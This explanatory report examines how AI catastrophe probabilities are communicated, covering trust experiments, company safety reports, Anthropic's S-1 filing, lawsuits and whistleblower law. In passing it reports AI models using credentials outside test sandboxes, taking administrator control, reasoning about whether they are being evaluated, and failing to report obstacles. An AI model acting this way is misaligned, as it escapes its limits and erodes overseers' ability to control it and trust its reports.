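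These results could explain anger at someone who asks, as Kahn did, how many deaths are worth preventing at what price, but they explain anger at someone who only states a probability much less well. "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" puts no price on anything, and a doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 10% death rate rarely causes outrage.

If the speaker keeps building the technology, listeners can infer from the stated probability that somebody has weighed everyone's lives against revenue or beating a competitor. Newport made this kind of complaint about Anthropic. Tetlock's results suggest that explaining how carefully the company had weighed the decision could make people angrier. If the company could show that lives were at stake on both sides, for instance because AI would also cure diseases, people might see a tragic choice and respect the deliberation. But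 they would have to believe the company, and the two children in Tetlock's hospital scenario had equally certain needs, unlike the lives at stake with AI.

Tetlock and Viscusi measured moral outrage and punishment. A person can think a hospital director is immoral and still trust his calculations, so these studies are better evidence about the attacks on character that some forecasters face than about whether people believe those forecasters.

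### AI warnings and AI scientists

Critics such as Tim van Erven have argued that talk of extinction is a smokescreen for the harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those harms would be.

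The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

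In the second experiment, one result favoured the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after the correction. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Across all the groups, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

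Individual readers don't seem to get distracted, at least not within a few minutes. But the experiments don't show whether a warning hurts the person who gives it. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trust in the speaker among their 19 outcomes, which ranged from fear of AI to willingness to sign a petition.

Readers can worry about extinction and still not find it a compelling reason to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

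A test like this only ranks messages, and the message that comes last may still be effective. The ranking can't show that extinction messages have no effect, let alone that they make the messenger less believable. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, wanted to find out what would mobilise the public to demand regulation, and a ranking is useful for that. But it was a poor guide to how many people a message would reach, as the huge audience for Jacob Coxon's post about extinction showed eleven months later.

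Surveys provide the best evidence on trust in AI scientists themselves. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare AI scientists with climate scientists and with scientists in general. Participants judged each group's credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to people like themselves, and rated AI scientists lowest overall.

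The difference came mainly from perceptions of prudence, particularly a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* also reports that opinions did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, though far more people were using AI. Views of AI scientists depended less on politics than views of climate scientists did. Distrust extends to their employers. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

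An AI researcher who warns of extinction therefore starts with less trust than a climate scientist, and the warning could raise or lower that trust. She may look honest because she agrees with the public that the field is reckless, but she also belongs to that field, which may count against her. The surveys can't separate these effects because they asked about AI scientists as a group and did not vary what any of them said.

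### An experiment on extinction percentages

No published experiment seems to have varied a stated percentage chance of human extinction and measured trust in the speaker. The studies of floods and shares are the closest evidence, but there are several reasons to expect different results for extinction.

Most readers know that rivers flood, and none of them would have thought a geologist mad for putting the chance of a flood at 20%. But many readers think the chance of extinction is close to zero, while the poll by The Argument found that others think disaster is likely. A researcher who says "10%" may sound hysterical to some readers and complacent to others, and the average effect across both groups could be near zero even if the effect on each was large.

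The geologist also did not cause the flood. If listeners treat forecasts as advice, as Collins and Mandel believe, then they will hear a high extinction estimate as advice to stop building the technology. A company researcher who gives such an estimate and keeps working on the technology seems to be ignoring her own advice, whereas a volcanologist who forecasts an eruption does not.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people take the same verbal probability to mean a higher number when the event is more severe. "A small chance" of extinction may therefore sound larger than the speaker intended, and a speaker who wants to avoid alarm could do better with a percentage. Experiments on mild hazards are likely to miss this possible advantage of numbers.

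A suitable experiment would first ask participants to estimate the risk themselves, about a week in advance so that the question doesn't influence their later answers. They would then read a short statement in which an AI researcher says nothing about likelihood, calls extinction within ten years "a real possibility", or gives it a 1%, 10% or 50% chance. Half of the participants would learn that she works for an AI company and half that she works at a university, making ten groups in total.

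The groups need to be large, because a small loss of trust matters if millions of people read the statement. A standard rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations between two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Detecting a small gap of 0.2 would take 400 people per group, or 4,000 in total. A gap of 0.1 would take 1,600 per group, or 16,000 in total, about 1.5 times as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparing readers who start out worried with those who don't would take even more.

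Ratings of trust are cheap to give, so the experiment should also check whether people use what the researcher tells them. Participants could guess the answer to a factual question about AI, see her answer, and guess again. The weight they give her is the share of the distance they move:

weight = (second guess − first guess) / (her answer − first guess)

If someone first guesses 20, sees that a speaker says 40, and changes to 30, they have moved 10 of the 20 points toward her answer, so the weight they give it is one half. If people who read "10%" move less than people who read "a real possibility", the number has reduced her influence on a subject where they can check whether she is right. Experimenters should ask separately about her honesty, competence and motives, since a reader might think she is sincere but foolish, or well informed but trying to sell something.

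Some participants could also read that ten years have passed without a catastrophe, then rate the researcher again. This would show whether a researcher who uses alarming words still keeps more credibility than one who gives a number.

The public may be the wrong audience to test. Managers, colleagues and officials decide whether a researcher keeps her job or gets called to testify, and they may react quite differently from online volunteers. They are also hard to recruit. With 1,000 of them, or 100 per group, the same rule gives a smallest detectable gap of 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment would detect a serious loss of trust but could easily miss a modest one.

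## What do AI companies disclose about catastrophe, and what does it expose them to?

An AI company can describe the same danger through its chief executive, its staff, its safety reports and the documents it files to sell shares. Percentages turn up mostly in interviews and personal posts. When a company writes in its own name and lawyers check the wording, it tends to choose "low" or "could" instead. Anthropic's statements since September 2025 show the pattern:

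| Channel | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interview on stage, September 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Post on X, September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, researcher | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Filing to sell shares, October 2026 | The company | Advanced AI "could" pose existential risks |
| Safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The company | Low risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour |

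The four statements are consistent. Amodei and Hubinger were talking about AI in general over the coming years, while the Mythos assessment covers one existing model, and Hubinger also called the risk from present models low. But someone who read only the company's official wording would not find a percentage.

### What "low" leaves out

In an October 2025 pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic called the risk of the model contributing to a later catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". Thirteen months later it rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two ratings cover slightly different outcomes, but even if they were strictly comparable, a reader couldn't tell whether dropping "very" meant the risk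 had doubled or grown a hundredfold. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by defining its terms with numbers.

Safety reports do contain plenty of numbers, but they are mostly rates of misbehaviour in tests. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software from everything else. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. To turn 3.1% into a catastrophe probability, an analyst would also need to know how often such opportunities arise in real use and how often taking one leads to disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million opportunities a year:

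1,000,000 × 0.031 = 31,000 violations

The yearly chance of a disaster is about 0.3% if one violation in ten million causes one, and about 27% if one in 100,000 does. The same test result is compatible with both figures, and nobody has measured what share of violations cause a disaster.

The test result may also be a poor guide to real use, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

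OpenAI's latest reports follow the same pattern. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compares the company's new models with GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them. These comparisons are useful, but they don't measure how likely any model is to kill people.

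OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defines the harm it is meant to prevent as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models by capability, with thresholds named "High" and "Critical". A "High" rating in biology means that a model could help someone cause such harm, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone will.

### Ninety-four pages of risk factors

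Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. A company must file an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public, and the document must list the main risks to buyers. Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's business reporters wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would handle the possible end of civilisation.

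The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing fill about 94 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, four and a half times as many as Meta used in its filing. The comparison with Meta makes Anthropic look more unusual than it is, since Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not known for warning about extinction, used 50,400. Companies commonly disclose sprawling lists of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Much of Anthropic's list concerns cloud contracts, debt and customers who might leave.

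The sentence that made headlines contains the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full, and it is hedged in three ways:

- It begins "Concerns have been raised", by people inside the company and outside it. Anthropic reports a worry without saying whether it shares it.
- The systems in question "could" pose such risks.
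- They could do so if companies do not develop, deploy and operate them with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

Hubinger also used "could" when he wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but he said who believed it, and he said the company did not yet have the main safeguard, a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Elsewhere in the S-1, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people or models have already got around them. A careful reader can combine this with the "if" in the famous sentence and conclude that the condition for safety isn't fully met, though Anthropic doesn't state that conclusion in the filing.

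Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI companies' documents, objected to this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). His first complaint is that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" because it wanted to claim a grand mission and still sound like a normal company. He also reads the S-1 as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. If he is right, the S-1 describes a commercial necessity for the same process that Hubinger named as the source of his 10%.

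The passages about catastrophe that reporters and Mowshowitz quote from the S-1 give no probability. Nolan mentions a range of 10% to 25%, but as Amodei's own estimate. The plaintiffs who sued Anthropic in November searched the S-1 for damaging admissions and took a warning about insurance from it, but they took their percentage from a 2025 interview, so the S-1 probably doesn't contain one.

Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity to cover the harm. This is probably the filing's most informative sentence about catastrophe, though like Kahn's death tolls, it concerns the size of a disaster and not its likelihood. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has promised some customers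 unlimited compensation for certain losses, and that insurance for its directors is getting more expensive.

A similar gap in insurance led Congress to cap reactor owners' liability in 1957. AI companies have no such cap, so they would have to pay for a disaster too big for insurers to cover. If that bankrupted the company, the victims would bear the remaining losses, because shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares.

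Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes roughly this complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He points out that the S-1 counts harms to the public only where they might become costs to Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. Chakravorti wants it to also file a "Public Risk Statement" for everyone else. His register of 103 AI risks draws on investigations, court cases and reports of harms, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people. A statement built that way would be strong on harms that have already happened but weak on extinction, because there are no past cases to draw on.

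### Candour as a risk factor

Anthropic also warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It added that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", a phrase Chakravorti highlights.

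Anthropic had already been in a political conflict, though not over a probability. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a security risk. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the security label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the filing says the fight could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins.

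Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In September a small news site, The State of AI, suggested that the S-1 would be a test. It argued that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign a document about it. The company had 94 pages in which to frighten investors into buying, but what it wrote was much tamer than Hubinger's post. This counts against the theory that Anthropic uses danger to sell itself, but it is only weak evidence of what the company wants, because securities lawyers tone down such filings.

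Despite its warnings, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher when trading began on November 19, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for more scrutiny before such risks became "intertwined with the public capital markets".

### Why a company must mention the risk but not the odds

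Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one it needed. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing they investigated properly, but the company generally can't. Buyers can recover no more than the offering price, which totals $81.3 billion in Anthropic's case.

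Whether an uncertain event is important enough to disclose depends on both its probability and its size, as the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Take an invented company worth $1 trillion whose directors privately see a 2% chance that an AI accident will bankrupt it:

0.02 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $20 billion

Judges don't have to do this multiplication, but a director would struggle to argue that $20 billion of expected losses was too small to mention, especially if an executive had publicly put the risk at 25%.

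The warning protects Anthropic against lawsuits from investors after a disaster short of extinction. If an attack with an AI-designed virus killed thousands of people and halved the share price, for example, Anthropic could respond that it had warned investors of the risk.

Companies can also face lawsuits for saying that something "could" happen when they know it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court in California let investors proceed with a case against Facebook because the company had described misuse of its users' data as a possibility when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. This legal risk may be why Anthropic reported past events plainly. Mills reports that the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to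 take administrator control and reached a person's private information.

Forecasts normally get more legal protection than statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects public companies from investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. But the law excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic did not have this protection in October. It could rely only on an older doctrine under which courts dismiss some claims about forecasts that came with specific enough warnings, which gives lawyers another reason to add them. Now that Anthropic's shares trade, a forecast in its annual report can get more protection than one in its S-1 did. The law applies only to investors' lawsuits, however, and would not protect the company from a suit by a nonprofit or a state.

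A sincere percentage might be safer than lawyers fear. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want to know. "We think the chance is 10%, and this is largely guesswork" could pass. But a company's estimate may appear to conflict with one its executives have given. If Anthropic wrote 5%, an investor's lawyer would ask about Amodei's 25%, and the company would have to explain that he was talking about a different outcome. The SEC's rules call for a discussion of risks, not their odds, so including a percentage would create this problem for no legal benefit.

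A written estimate can also hurt a company in front of a jury. Lawyers who advise AI companies about probabilities will know the story of Ford's Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1973 Ford staff calculated that a safety change to prevent fires in cars that rolled over would cost $137 million. They valued the deaths (180), injuries and burned cars it would prevent at $49.5 million. Reporters made the memo the symbol of the Pinto, but Ford had written it for regulators, about rollovers in all American cars, and used the government's own value for a life. The judge in the best-known Pinto trial didn't even let the jury see the memo, according to a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, but Ford's reputation suffered anyway.

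### The November lawsuits

On November 12, 2026, seventeen days after Anthropic predicted litigation, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the nonprofits want to stop all five from developing advanced AI systems. The nonprofits' lead counsel is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

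Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* first lists incidents that have already happened, including the July break-in by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which the company noticed only days later, an intrusion into an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then turns to the companies' own warnings and comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." David Sacks had accused Anthropic of making the danger up, but these plaintiffs accept it as real and ask a judge to act on it.

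Most of the quotations are accurate, but the plaintiffs have joined some of them together in ways that make them stronger:

- They report Amodei's 25% correctly, but then say that the threat includes a large biological attack, and cite an article from July 2023, two years before he gave the number. Earlier they say that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on devastation up to and including the death of everyone. Amodei's 25% was not an estimate of deaths.
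- They quote Sam Altman's remark from 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. It sounds like a joke, and he made it in the year OpenAI was founded. A blog post they quote alongside it, which called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, is more serious and came out ten months before the company began.
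- They write that Altman prepares for survival because AI might attack. In the 2016 New Yorker profile they cite, he talked first about a synthetic virus, and then about AI and nuclear war.
- They say that Anthropic admitted "just this week" that insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe. They cite an amended S-1 of November 10, but the warning was already in the October version.

A jury might not care about these differences, but they show speakers how a probability can change when other people repeat it. Within fourteen months of Amodei giving his figure, someone retelling it had added a bioweapon.

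Under California's rules of evidence, a company usually can't keep its own statements out of court as hearsay, including the S-1 and probably a chief executive's interviews. To use other employees' statements in the same way, the plaintiffs generally have to show that the company had authorised those employees to speak for it on the subject. A disclaimer such as "in a personal capacity" therefore protects the company more in a California court than it did in the headlines. The plaintiffs could still use a researcher's post to show that the company knew some of its experts were worried.

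The suit relies on a statute that bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Private plaintiffs can get a court order or their money back under it, but not damages. Since 2004 they have also had to show that the practice cost them money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice, so the nonprofits could meet it this way. But a 25% chance of a terrible future does not help them meet it, because nobody has yet lost money to that future. The companies can also argue that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

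No ruling had been reported by early December. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the first responses were due December 12 at the earliest.

Frank statements made the complaint more vivid, but they do not seem to be why Anthropic was sued. The plaintiffs also sued Meta, and the complaint's opening pages quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg only as saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Building the most advanced models seems to have been enough to make a company a defendant.

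A few days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also alleges deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Within a week, the nonprofits had used companies' warnings against them and the state had used OpenAI's reassurances against it. A company can avoid both kinds of accusation by saying nothing about risk, unless a law requires it to disclose.

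California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and, when they release a new model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping control. Developers don't have to give a percentage. Materially false or misleading statements about these risks can bring fines of up to $1 million, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by calling a risk "low" when its own assessors thought otherwise, but probably not by making an honest guess that turned out wrong.

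### What protects the staff

In June 2024, a few weeks after reporters exposed the exit papers that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign at OpenAI, he and twelve other current and former AI company employees published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws "focus on illegal activity", and most of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to do four things:

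- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

By then, OpenAI had released most former staff from their promises not to disparage it. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

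SB 53 turned part of the letter into law. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and tell them what happens to each complaint. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not a post on X. It may also not protect engineers who train models and have no safety duties, which could include Jacob Coxon, who worked in pretraining.

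The requirement that the danger be "specific and substantial" is a further obstacle. Hubinger's estimate concerned systems that nobody has built yet, so he might have had trouble showing a specific danger even if he had taken the estimate to the attorney general.

Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees some more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars public companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. A researcher who believes her employer's filings understate the danger can now report that to the SEC as suspected fraud. She would again have to tell an official rather than the public. California also has an old law against punishing employees for political activity. It might cover a post that argues for regulation, but a post that only states a probability isn't obviously political.

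A researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe can itself be confidential information. If she has said "10%" for two years and says "30%" in the week her company finishes training a new model, she has revealed something about that model, even if she doesn't describe any tests. The company could reasonably object, though she might also have good reason to think the public ought to know.

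### What the outside assessors may publish

Outside assessors have less to lose by speaking, but they need to be able to see enough and publish what they find. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that it can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

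Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is a bit flattering, because METR is there only by agreement. A bank can't make its examiners leave, and they work for a government that can order the bank to change what it does. But METR is better placed to publicize its findings, because US law keeps examiners' findings about individual banks secret.

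How much the redaction rights matter depends on what counts as confidential. A company has good reason to remove working instructions for a cyberattack. It would have a much weaker reason to remove a 5% estimate of the chance of losing control of its next model, but it might argue that the estimate reveals how capable the model is. In their announcements, the companies describe redaction as a way to protect sensitive details, but outsiders won't know how they use it until an assessor writes something damaging to a company.

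### Should companies publish a probability?

The main argument for publishing catastrophe probabilities is that people inside these companies already hold such estimates and act on them. A reader who sees "low" in a safety report and "over 10%" in a post has to guess how the two relate. A published figure for a specific outcome over a specific period would let regulators compare companies and let outsiders notice when a company's estimate rises. Nuclear regulators have worked with estimated meltdown rates for decades, knowing that the estimates are uncertain. Publishing would also spare individual researchers from choosing between staying silent and writing a post that goes viral.

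A company would first have to decide whose estimate to publish. Amodei and Hubinger have given different figures for different outcomes, and the directors may never have made an estimate. The company could avoid choosing by surveying staff confidentially, but journalists would still quote only the median or the highest answer in headlines.

The objection about false precision is fair but limited, because a company can publish a range and say that it is a guess. The test results show why that range would be embarrassingly wide. In the sandbox example, one unmeasured factor moved the answer from 0.3% to 27%.

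Incentives are a bigger problem. Suppose two companies both privately believe the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If only one publishes its estimate, its rival can quote the figure to customers, and plaintiffs can quote it to a judge. Each company does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Asteroid trackers agreed in advance on when they must issue warnings, but they don't compete for customers. If every AI company had to publish an estimate, none would gain by keeping quiet, but each would have an incentive to publish a low number. A company that believed 10% and published 0.1% would be unlikely to get caught, because ten years without a catastrophe would barely help anyone tell which estimate was right.

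Estimates for smaller and more frequent events would be harder to fake. Suppose a company says there is a 5% chance in any quarter that one of its models will break into an outside system, and it happens in six of the next twelve quarters. If the 5% were right and the quarters were independent, the chance of six or more would be about one in 90,000. The company would have to admit it was wrong or explain why the events were connected. It could still give any estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because accuracy about break-ins is weak evidence of whether a company can judge the risk of extinction.
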